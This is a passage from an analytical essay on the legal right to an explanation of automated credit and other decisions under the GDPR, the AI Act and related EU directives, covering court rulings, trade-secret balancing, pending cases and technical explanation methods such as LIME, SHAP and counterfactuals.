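With these four items, CK could have recalculated her score, as the applicant can with the invented lender's formula. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether it had used that rule.

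The Vienna court had good reason to be suspicious. The score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to CK showed *very good* credit standing, but the profile that led to the refusal of her phone contract apparently rated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. Even a clear explanation of the disclosed score would not have explained the refusal.

### What the Court decided

Paragraph 57 of the judgment gives the person "a genuine right to an explanation". The right covers both how the mechanism behind the decision works, which calls for some global explanation, and the result in her case, which calls for a local one. Metikoš concludes that the reference to the result refutes Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, and their reading does seem hard to reconcile with it. The judges reasoned mainly that someone who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it, which is close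 to Selbst and Powles's argument.

Under paragraph 58, the controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The words "actually applied" matter because CK's two ratings conflicted. If the Vienna court confirms that the unfavourable profile existed, paragraph 65 requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it arrived at that profile and why the profile differed from the score it had sent CK.

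The explanation also has to be short and understandable. Under paragraph 59 of the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Under paragraph 61, the complexity of the calculation doesn't release the controller from its duty to explain, and the person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. A bank therefore can't refuse to explain a decision by saying that nobody can read its neural network. Metikoš cites the Dutch lawyer Arnoud Engelfriet, who doubts that opaque models always have a stable logic that anyone could put into human terms. If a bank's model had no such logic, the bank apparently could not lawfully use it for fully automated decisions, though the judgment doesn't draw this conclusion.

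CK did not get everything on the expert's list.

| What the expert wanted | Where the judgment leaves it |
|---|---|
| The personal data used | The company must make clear which data it used. She can check the data themselves under the general right of access. |
| The formula | Sending it does not fulfil the duty to explain. |
| Her value for each factor | The judgment doesn't address this, but the company may need it to explain the result. |
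| The intervals | The judgment doesn't address these either. Information on how changes in her data would alter the result would reveal some of them. |
| Other people's scores | These are other people's data, so a court or regulator must first weigh the interests. |

Metikoš's column *A Procedural Sedative* (2025) criticises the judgment's treatment of the formula. He reads the judgment as excluding technical information because ordinary people wouldn't understand it, but a computer scientist examining the system on their behalf might. Without that information, he argues, the controller, which has an interest in avoiding accountability, chooses the explanation and can use it to calm people down rather than help them.

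Paragraph 59, however, only rules out a formula alone as a sufficient explanation. It does not follow that a person can never demand the formula as well. The part of the judgment on trade secrets would also make little sense if controllers only ever owed descriptions too general to be secret. Still, the CJEU quotes earlier guidelines by the EU's data protection authorities, under which controllers need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm, and controllers will rely on that passage.

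Metikoš's other complaint, that people have a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one, is overstated, because a controller that explains a procedure it didn't apply breaches Article 15(1)(h), as paragraphs 58 and 65 of CK make clear. But CK doesn't give the applicant a way to find out whether this has happened. The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can use it to check that the decision really rested on it, and the Court of Justice did not impose that condition. Data protection authorities can check, because they can demand all the information they need for their investigations, but to the applicant a faithful explanation and an invented one may look the same.

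### Explaining the decision without the model

Companies are likely to find paragraph 62 the most useful part of the judgment. For profiling like that in CK's case, the national court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a controller can give without describing its model. This raises the question of whether such an explanation satisfies the right.

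Suppose the invented lender writes to the applicant: "With an income of 45,000 euros, you would have got the loan." A single counterfactual like this should not be enough. Paragraph 61 requires that she be able to tell which of her data the lender used, and this explanation mentions only one of the three inputs.

A better letter would name all three inputs and add that she would also have got the loan with a third year in the job or without the missed payment. She could then contest the missed payment if it was a mistake. The letter would contain no points, weights or threshold, and she couldn't use it to work out anyone else's score. Whether it is sufficient depends on how one reads paragraph 62. The words "transparent and intelligible" concern the form of an explanation. Paragraphs 57 and 58 set out its content, including the mechanism and the principles behind it. The formal ruling at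 the end of the judgment repeats the requirement to explain procedure and principles and doesn't mention counterfactuals. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise presents a counterfactual as something that "could in particular be appropriate", alongside the duty to describe how the controller used the data.

On the better reading, therefore, a controller may keep its formula secret but must accompany any counterfactuals it gives with some plain account of how its system works. For the invented lender, a global explanation with very little detail might be enough, such as a statement that it adds points for income and time in the job, deducts points for missed payments and refuses everyone below a fixed total.

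Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, questions whether the counterfactual method adequately explains the outputs of AI systems. One weakness is that the controller can choose which of many true counterfactuals to send. By contrast, the blog post *"What if…?"-explanations* suggests that a refused borrower would probably benefit most from a local explanation that also recommends reasonable steps towards a better outcome. That may well be true for someone who wants recourse, but the CJEU based the right to an explanation on contesting decisions.

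### Trade secrets

Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The court held in paragraph 75 of its judgment that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a member state may not decide in advance the result of a balancing exercise that EU law requires in each case.

Paragraphs 74 and 76 set out a procedure instead. A controller that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must hand the material to the competent data protection authority or court. That body weighs the interests and decides how much of the material the person receives. Under Recital 63, this balancing should not leave the person with no information at all.

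This procedure is an improvement for people like CK, whose request Dun & Bradstreet had resisted merely by claiming a trade secret. It could also make the explanation easier to check, because a judge who sees the formula can compare the two.

Metikoš expects companies to use the procedure mainly to "delay, delay, delay". Data protection authorities are already overloaded, and he suspects that only the most determined and patient people will get their explanations. The GDPR normally gives a controller one month to answer a request for access, or three in complicated cases, but it sets no deadline for weighing the interests. Palazzo also fears that this weighing could hinder accountability, and argues that trade secrets should justify refusing an explanation only in exceptional cases. The judgment doesn't go as far as Palazzo, since it rules out a blanket refusal but doesn't presume that the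 person's interest prevails.

The seriousness of the problem depends on how often explanations reveal secrets. Jean Richard de la Tour, the Advocate General who advised the judges in CK's case, thought this very unlikely, because an explanation only describes how a system works. Dutch courts seem to have taken a similar view before the judgment. Metikoš reports that companies often plead trade secrets and other people's privacy but seldom succeed, and that X, Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola all failed with these arguments. In September 2024, the bank bunq persuaded a court in The Hague with a different objection, that customers could use an explanation to evade its fraud detection and so undermine its duties under financial supervision law. If regulators are as sceptical as the Dutch judges, most claims of secrecy should fail, but an applicant may still have to wait two years for that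 outcome.

### How courts and regulators have applied the right

Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, survey cases from courts and data protection authorities across the EU. They group the disputes into three kinds: which decisions the right covers, what an explanation must contain, and how to balance the right against other interests. They expect the same questions to arise under the AI Act.

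Article 15(1)(h) requires information on the logic of automated decisions "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers. In cases against Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam court of appeal limited this right to solely automated decisions on 4 April 2023, rejecting the reading that "at least" extends it to other automated decisions. Whether a person has the right therefore depends largely on whether a human took part in the decision. According to Metikoš, the Amsterdam district court held in a case against X in July 2024 that human involvement in the design of a system does not count.

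The most detailed decision on the content of the explanation came later in OQ's case, when the administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled on 19 November 2025. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the 137-page judgment. OQ had applied to TeamBank for a loan of 5,000 euros in July 2018. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the bank treated as a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no negative entries about her. The bank argued that the score was only one of several factors, but the court found that the bank relied on it heavily enough for Article 22 to apply, partly because SCHUFA had built a special model for this bank's loans.

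SCHUFA must now explain to her:

- which of her data it actually used, and whether these included data about her neighbourhood
- which factors influenced the score most, in order
- why these factors help to predict whether someone will repay
- how changes in her data would have altered the score
- why 85.96% counted as a high risk

SCHUFA may keep its formulas, exact weights and comparison groups secret. The court saw no plausible reason to keep the rest secret, especially since SCHUFA had announced in April 2025 that it would introduce a score people could calculate themselves.

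Under this judgment, counterfactuals are only one part of the explanation, so companies that rely on paragraph 62 alone may not be doing enough. The ranking of factors is a rough form of feature attribution, and explaining why a factor predicts repayment involves the model as a whole and even its justification. However, Metikoš's prediction about technical information has come true, because OQ still can't recalculate her score. She first asked SCHUFA for an explanation in August 2018. The judgment obliges the Hessian authority to act against SCHUFA but lets it choose the means, and the court allowed an appeal.

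In August 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court likewise required the credit agency KSV1870 to explain the scoring procedure it had actually applied. A month later, the Austrian data protection authority went further in a case that the privacy group noyb brought for a client whom an energy supplier had turned away because of an automated credit check. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the authority found KSV1870's scoring to be a prohibited automated decision, restricted the processing and ordered both KSV1870 and the supplier to disclose information.

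Regulators have also fined companies for failing to explain automated decisions. In Hamburg, a financial company automatically refused credit cards to several people with good credit standing and didn't adequately explain why when they asked. The city's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined it 492,000 euros, according to the commissioner's interim report, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company accepted the fine, which would have been higher if it had not cooperated and improved its procedures. The Berlin commissioner had earlier fined a bank 300,000 euros for failing to explain an automated credit card refusal, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*.

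Despite these decisions, there is still no general test for when information is "meaningful". *Going beyond computer says no* (2026), an article in the *Tilburg Law Review*, notes that the CJEU left the question open and draws on computer science and American standards bodies for more concrete guidelines.

### What may change

A case pending before the EU Court of Justice could narrow the right considerably. In C-568/25, an Austrian consumer association is suing the mail-order company Universal Versand. According to the Austrian supreme court's reference (Oberster Gerichtshof, *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing*, 2025), when a customer wants to pay by invoice or in instalments, the company's system automatically estimates the risk that she won't pay. It uses data such as her address, her age and the type of goods. The company tells customers that people with a free email provider are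 statistically a higher risk than those who pay for one. A customer who is unknown to the credit agency or rated "red" can pay only by credit card or PayPal.

The supreme court asks whether this affects the customer "significantly". It is inclined to think it does not, as long as she has other reasonable ways to pay, but it is unsure after the SCHUFA judgment. The average order is worth 650 euros, and for someone who doesn't have that much money at once, the offer to pay by PayPal may amount to a refusal. If the CJEU decides that the effect is not significant, Article 22 does not apply. On the Amsterdam court's reading, customers then also lose the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), so they could not use it to find out whether their email address had counted against them.

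The Austrian judges also ask when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract, and in particular whether the automation itself has to be necessary. The lower courts had accepted that people could not check 50,000 to 60,000 orders a month and that customers expect an immediate answer. Yet the company's employees already check the "yellow" ratings by hand. The judges also ask who must prove that the data are suitable for predicting non-payment. If the company must prove it, it will have to justify its model as well as describe it.

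The legislators may answer the question about necessity first. The Commission's "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would amend Article 22 of the GDPR so that a controller could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. This would legalise more automated decisions, but controllers would still have to explain them, because the Commission did not propose to change Article 15(1)(h).

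Another proposed amendment, which could affect explanations more directly, would let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Commission's package weakens workers' data rights. It also notes that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Under the amendment, a lender might object that a refused applicant wants a loan, not data protection. She would have a good answer, because the CJEU regards contesting the decision, itself a GDPR right, as the main purpose of the explanation.

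The amendments are not law yet. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), Parliament still had no position a few days later. The final negotiations cannot begin until it has one. Until the amendments pass, Article 22 applies in its current wording, and a refused applicant can ask for an explanation under the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment.

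## Which right applies when a human takes part in the decision?

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions that software makes on its own. When a loan officer takes a real part in refusing a loan, that right probably does not apply, and the applicant has to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act. That article covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a person takes part in the decision.

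When software decides alone, both rights could apply at once. Under Article 86(3), however, Article 86 applies "only to the extent that" EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere. The words "to the extent" suggest an item-by-item comparison. If the GDPR gives an applicant half of what Article 86 provides, she can still claim the other half under Article 86. BEUC instead takes Article 86(3) to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply at all whenever the GDPR's right does, but the item-by-item reading fits the text better and would also serve consumers better.

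| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision with such effects, on the basis of an Annex III system's output, which the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Technology | Any automated processing of personal data | High-risk AI systems only |
| Who owes the explanation | The controller, which may be the agency that calculated a decisive score | The deployer that takes the decision |
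| What it must cover | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and the result | The system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
| Limits | Case-by-case balancing against trade secrets and other people's data; legal restrictions | No right for critical infrastructure; exceptions in EU or national law |
| What she can do next | Demand human intervention and contest the decision | Complain to the market surveillance authority |

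Each right covers some cases that the other does not. If a bank automatically refuses people under a points formula that a manager wrote by hand, the GDPR applies, but the AI Act may not. Article 86 of the AI Act, however, also covers decisions in which people take part. Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, adds that Article 86 protects companies as well as individuals, because it refers to "any affected person". That may be correct, but it won't help a company seeking a loan, because the credit-scoring entry in Annex III covers only natural persons.

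### One refusal, three procedures

Suppose again that the applicant scored 45 when the bank required 50. Suppose also that the bank runs its own scoring model, that the model counts as an AI system because it learned its weights from past loans, and that Article 86 already applies in practice. Her file and score stay the same throughout, and only the loan officer's part in the decision changes.

If the software refuses every applicant who scores below 50 and nobody reviews the file, the GDPR right applies. The bank should tell the applicant which data it used, that the missed payment lowered her score, how different data would have changed the result, and, in plain terms, how the scoring works. Article 86 adds almost nothing here. She could use it to ask about the system's role, but the answer would be a single sentence, and the GDPR already requires the bank to disclose that it makes solely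 automated decisions.

Suppose an officer opens every file, looks at the score and confirms it in all but two of 1,000 cases. A human formally makes each decision, but according to Nizioł, a decision escapes Article 22 of the GDPR only if a person has a real influence on its content. This officer has hardly any. The SCHUFA judgment supports this view, because the Court treated a score as the decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. So the GDPR probably still applies, and the bank owes the same explanation as before.

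The bank should also tell the applicant that the officer followed the score and had no reasoning of her own. The applicant would then learn that nobody has yet considered her case, and under the GDPR she can demand that somebody does. A letter saying that "an experienced member of staff reviewed your application" would hide this.

The position is different if the officer weighs the score with other evidence. Suppose the bank lets her approve someone who scores below 50 if she finds a good reason. She reads the applicant's payslips, which show a steady income, and is inclined to approve the loan. Then she phones the applicant, learns that the branch where the applicant works will close in the spring, and refuses the loan.

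The GDPR right to an explanation probably doesn't apply here, at least on the Amsterdam appeal court's reading, which limits it to solely automated decisions. The applicant can still get a copy of her personal data, including the score, but she needs Article 86 for an explanation. The refusal seems to rest on the score, because the score put her in the group of people who needed a good reason to be approved. The bank might object that it refused her because of the branch and not the score, and this objection becomes stronger if a court reads the word "mainly" from recital 171 into Article 86.

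The bank should tell her that she scored 45, that people who score below 50 get a loan only if an officer finds a good reason, and that the officer was free to approve hers. It should also tell her what the officer looked at and that the closure of the branch was the deciding factor.

The officer's reasoning matters because explanations of the score no longer explain the decision. The applicant would have scored 60 without the missed payment, but the officer might still have refused the loan because her job was about to disappear. If she received only the counterfactual about her score, she would spend her time disputing an old payment. Knowing the officer's reason would let her reply that her employer is moving her to another branch.

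Nizioł suggests the Polish code of administrative procedure as a model for such explanations. A Polish authority must state the legal basis of its decision, the facts it considers proven, the evidence it relied on and why it rejected other evidence. A bank has no legal basis to cite for an ordinary refusal, but the other requirements transfer well to private decisions. The officer would have to say why she found the payslips unconvincing. Nizioł also points out that Polish banking law already gives people a right to have the basis of a creditworthiness decision explained.

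Anyone with the formula and the data can recalculate a score, but nobody can rerun the officer's judgement to check whether the reason she gives is the one she acted on. A note she wrote in the file before deciding would be better evidence than a letter the bank writes after a complaint, but Article 86 doesn't expressly require such a note.

The applicant usually can't tell which of these procedures the bank followed. The bank knows, and it has a motive to say that its officers weigh the evidence, because Article 22 of the GDPR then neither restricts the decision nor gives her a right to contest it. She would do well to ask under both the GDPR and the AI Act in the same letter. The bank's explanation of the system's role, which she can request under Article 86 of the AI Act, may give her the evidence she needs to show that Article 22 applies. Courts don't have to accept the bank's description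 either. In OQ's case against SCHUFA, the Wiesbaden court did not simply accept TeamBank's statement that the score was only one factor among several.

If the bank buys the score from a credit agency and its officer weighs it with other evidence, the applicant may have no right to an explanation of the score. The score isn't a decision under the SCHUFA judgment, because the bank doesn't draw strongly enough on it. Under Article 86, the bank could argue that it isn't a deployer because it only buys a score and doesn't "use" an AI system. The agency does use the system, but it didn't refuse the applicant. Nizioł would apply the reasoning of the SCHUFA judgment to Article 86, but that helps only where the score clearly affects the outcome. A simpler solution would be for a court to hold that a bank uses the AI system when it orders a score for each applicant. Even then, as Nizioł warns, the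 bank may be unable to explain the score because it has never seen the method behind it.

### How much the GDPR leaves for Article 86

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 86 adds much to the GDPR. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, thinks it adds little. He reads *Dun & Bradstreet* as already giving people a comprehensive explanation of AI-based decisions, so Article 86 mainly adds an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure. He still considers this addition important. For example, someone who learns how several AI systems worked together in a decision may be able to bring a product liability claim.

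Radtke's conclusion depends on his view that the two rights have practically the same scope. He supports that view by arguing that every decision about a particular person involves personal data. That is nearly always true, but it shows only that the decision involves automated processing of personal data, not that the processing was the *sole* basis for the decision, which Article 22 also requires. Radtke is therefore persuasive about refusals that are based on the score alone or that the officer just confirms, but his argument doesn't cover cases in which the officer phones the applicant.

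AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), which appeared before the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, also expected a large overlap, but saw the value of Article 86 in partly automated decisions. In one of its examples, a public body uses an algorithm to flag people for possible fraud, and officials then investigate them. Suppose an official finds undeclared income and stops someone's benefit. The undeclared income fully explains that decision, but not why the office investigated this person rather than her neighbour. An explanation of the system's role would tell her that an algorithm had selected her. Without knowing that, she has little reason to suspect discrimination. It is debatable, though, whether the decision to stop the benefit is still "on the basis of" the algorithm's output.

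AlgoSoc also says that only Article 86 can cover decisions based on anonymised or aggregated data, such as anonymous GPS records. Radtke's opposing view is more convincing. Software that assigns shifts may use only sales forecasts, but once it gives a particular worker the night shift, it has processed data about her.

Nizioł reads Article 86 most broadly, concluding that it could apply to almost every decision, partly or fully automated, that uses a high-risk system. This reading gives too little weight to Article 86(3), which excludes from Article 86 whatever the GDPR already provides. *Déjà vu?* (2025), an article in the *Journal of AI Law and Regulation*, concludes more moderately that Article 86 complements the protection under Article 22 of the GDPR. That seems right for decisions in which a human has a real say.

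BEUC focuses more on what people can do with an explanation than on which law entitles them to it. It argues that the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet* carries over to the AI Act, because both laws require "meaningful" information and the CJEU interpreted that word in light of the rights the information serves. It quotes the law professor Margot Kaminski, who made the same point in 2019 when she wrote that someone with a right to correction needs to see errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors counted. BEUC also cites *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about a man who could not get a security clearance for work at an event in Brussels. When he asked about the police data on him, the supervisory body told him only that it had made the necessary checks. The CJEU held that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile.

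Applied to Article 86, this argument leads to BEUC's two-step process. A consumer first asks the deployer for an explanation, then complains to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 if the answer suggests an infringement. Since an Article 85 complaint requires grounds for thinking that somebody broke the Act, an explanation meant to support the right to complain should contain the facts that would supply those grounds.

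The argument works well for the deployer's own duties. A bank knows whether it told the applicant about the scoring model, whether the officer was trained and whether she had the power to overrule the score. These facts concern the system's role in the procedure, so Article 86 can cover them. The argument works less well for biased training data and poor validation, because the evidence is in the provider's file. The applicant would have to complain based on a suspicion and leave it to the authority to obtain the file.

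### Consumer loans and platform work

Two directives give some people a right to an explanation whether or not a human took part in the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) covers most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages. Under Article 18, when a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

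When a loan officer weighs a credit score before deciding, the directive's right to an explanation fits better than either of the other two rights. It doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, it doesn't depend on the definition of an AI system, and it comes with a review. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, before Article 86 could be of any practical use. However, a directive binds member states rather than banks, so an applicant whose country has missed the deadline for putting it into national law can't enforce it directly against a private lender.

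The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) protects people who work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers, whether they are employees or self-employed. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Workers have a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took "or supported". If a platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. A human must take any decision to suspend or close an account, so on the Amsterdam court's reading of the GDPR, drivers might get no explanation of these decisions without the directive. Workers can also ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to answer.

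Both directives are EU law, so Article 86 also does not apply to the extent that they already give a right to an explanation. Once a lender has explained its assessment under the Consumer Credit Directive, the consumer can claim little more under Article 86, except an explanation of any reasons unrelated to her creditworthiness. Article 86 should matter most where no other EU law gives a similar right, for instance when a recruiter, a university or a benefits office uses a high-risk system and a member of staff makes the final decision.

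### The first cases before the Court of Justice

The Sofia District Court referred the first questions about Article 86 to the CJEU. In the first case, the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria is suing a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the customer argues that Article 86 applies to the company's automatic calculation of its fees.

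The Official Journal of the European Union's notice *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions from a Bulgarian court. The court asks whether a consumer may learn which algorithm produced his invoices and what went into it, and whether a judge can demand the source code. It also asks whether lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" must be involved when a trader uses such a system. If the trader explains its calculation only after suing, the court asks whether the consumer can still be made to bear part of the costs.

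The customer has a weak case under Article 86. Telephone billing isn't on the Annex III list, and software that multiplies minutes by a tariff probably isn't AI. Article 86 was also not due to apply for almost two years when the court sent its questions in November 2024. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, still treated the case as undecided in May 2026 and thought it could not yet succeed under Article 86.

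The same court made a second request in July 2025, in a case between the same parties. The CJEU rejected it on 18 December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's notice *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), the Bulgarian court hadn't given enough information about why it needed an answer or how the EU rules related to national law. The rejection is therefore not evidence of how the CJEU reads Article 86.

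Another case from Sofia, C-245/25, raises a better question about human involvement, namely whether an expert's check of software results is enough to satisfy the right to an explanation. This is one of ten questions in the case, a dispute between two insurers. The court wants to rely on a report that an expert prepared with software. The software simulates road accidents from data that the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026). The expert checked the results against his own professional knowledge.

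The expert's check shouldn't replace an explanation. It may make the result more reliable, but the insurer that loses the case still won't know how he arrived at it. The Bulgarian court also asks whether the expert must give a full account of the algorithm. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* lists the case as pending and explains why either answer is a problem. Courts can hardly use proprietary software if the CJEU requires a full account, but without that requirement, how much the parties can find out depends on the software's licence. Article 86 offers a middle way because it requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, not of the algorithm. The expert could state the speeds and braking distances he entered, the assumptions he changed and why he found the simulation plausible.

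The CJEU may never answer this question. Annex III covers AI that a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses to research and interpret facts and law. According to EU Law Radar, a literal reading excludes an expert's software, although the risk of error is the same whoever runs the program. The Sofia court also asks whether it may refer questions about provisions that don't apply yet. If the answer is no, the CJEU could leave the other questions unanswered.

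None of the 27 questions in C-806/24 and C-245/25 concerns Article 86(3), or how much weight a score must have in a human decision for that decision to be "on the basis of" the score. Even full answers would leave open whether a loan applicant has a claim under Article 86 when a loan officer weighed the evidence, and what remains of that claim where the GDPR also applies.

Guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together might settle some of this sooner. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, is preparing them with the Commission. In January 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, announced that the guidelines would come out later that year. In March, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quoted an official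 as saying that the drafters would not wait for the pending changes to the two laws. By early December, however, no draft appeared to be out.

In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia reports that an EDPB legal officer told a conference in Dublin that the planned guidelines are to cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. The officer expected that meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements could help a company meet some of the GDPR's. That would help a bank that wants to send one letter covering both laws, but she did not mention Article 86(3), and the guidelines will not bind the courts.

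## How is a single decision explained, and when does the explanation mislead?

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies a technical method for explaining a decision, although the Court of Justice has accepted counterfactuals as one possible form of explanation. A lender with a readable points formula hardly needs a method, but one with a random forest or a neural network does, and will probably use LIME, SHAP or a search for counterfactuals. All three run altered copies of the applicant's file through the model and record how the output changes. They differ in which copies they make and what they calculate from the results, so they can explain the same refusal differently.

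### LIME: a simple model near the case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. To explain why a random forest refused an applicant, the lender's software would:

1. make thousands of copies of her file and change some of the inputs in each
2. run the forest on every copy and record the score
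3. give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from her real file
4. fit a simple formula to the recorded scores, usually a sum of a few inputs with a coefficient for each, so that errors on the heavily weighted copies count most

The coefficients are the explanation. If f is the forest, x her file and z a copy of it, LIME chooses the simple formula g that minimises

*Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)*, with *π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)*

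Here D is the distance between the copy and her file, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance. Ω penalises complexity, for instance by ruling out any formula with more than five inputs. Ribeiro and his co-authors ran the calculation on a laptop in less than three seconds for a forest of 1,000 trees and 5,000 copies.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a model that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer could not have found this problem from the accuracy figure, but can see from LIME's explanation what to repair.

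A refused applicant is in a weaker position, because she can't rerun the method or inspect its settings. Someone has to choose σ, and a different choice can change the coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues also warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no simple sum that describes it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits the copies and showing the user the result. It would be sensible for a bank to include that result in its letter.

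They were more optimistic about chance, and described LIME as fairly robust to the random choice of copies. Later evidence is less favorable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares the effect of recoding a continuous input into bands, as a bank might do with incomes, with the effect of running LIME again. Rerunning LIME changed its ranking of the inputs more than the recoding did. An applicant who asked twice might therefore get her reasons in a different order, even though neither her file nor the model had changed.

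### SHAP: dividing up the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the participants. SHAP likewise divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average score among the inputs.

The calculation starts from the average, as if the model knew nothing about her. It then reveals her inputs one at a time and notes how much the expected score moves at each step. The size of a step usually depends on what the model already knows, so SHAP repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. For n inputs, the share of input i is

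*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the expected score when the model knows only the inputs in S. The second bracket is what input i adds at that point, its marginal contribution. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Added together, the shares recover the output:

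*f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ*, where φ₀ is the average score

For a plain weighted sum with independent inputs, each input's share is its weight times the applicant's value minus the average, so the missed payment's share in the lender's original formula is −15 × (1 − 0.4) = −9. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets S, so for complicated models the software usually estimates the shares from a sample. One such estimate, KernelSHAP, is LIME with a particular choice of weights for the copies. LIME's own weights are heuristic, as Lundberg and Lee point out, and with them the shares need not add up to the score.

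Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the score has three properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The proof applies only once someone has decided what v(S) means, such as what score to expect from the model when the applicant's income is withheld, so it doesn't settle on its own which explanation is right.

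*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common ways to fill in an input, such as income, that the explanation treats as unknown. The software can use the income of one reference applicant, average over the incomes of many applicants, or average only over applicants who match the person being scored on the inputs already known. The last two methods give the same shares only if the inputs are independent of each other, and in a loan file they are not. Under the third method, even an input the model ignores can receive a share. Suppose a lender's model doesn't use age, but older applicants tend to have spent longer in their jobs. Knowing an applicant's age then changes her expected score, so age can receive a share.

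### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that would have been enough

LIME and SHAP both summarise many altered files in a few numbers. A counterfactual is a single altered file that gets the other result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), and wrote the search for it as a minimisation over altered files x′:

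*λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)*

The first term is large when the altered file's score is far from the target y′, and the second is large when the altered file is far from the real one. The software raises λ step by step until it finds a file whose score is close enough to the target. If the bank runs that file through the model and the result is an approval, the counterfactual is true of the model.

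What counts as the smallest change depends on the distance d. As a first choice, the paper recommends

*d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ*

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between an applicant's value for input k and the median value. Dividing by it makes differences in euros comparable with differences in years. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs.

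The paper shows how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With ordinary squared distance, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6 to get an average prediction. Adjusting the distance for how widely each input varies changed the answer, for the same student and model, to a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1.

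The same happens with the lender's formula. The applicant who scored 45 needed either 5,000 euros more income or a third year in her job. If the lender measures income in thousands of euros and job length in years, the income change is 5 and the extra year is 1, so the extra year is the smaller change. But suppose incomes typically lie 10,000 euros from the median income, and job lengths one year from the median job length. The recommended formula divides each change by its typical distance, which gives 0.5 for income and 1 for the extra year, so the lender would write to her about income.

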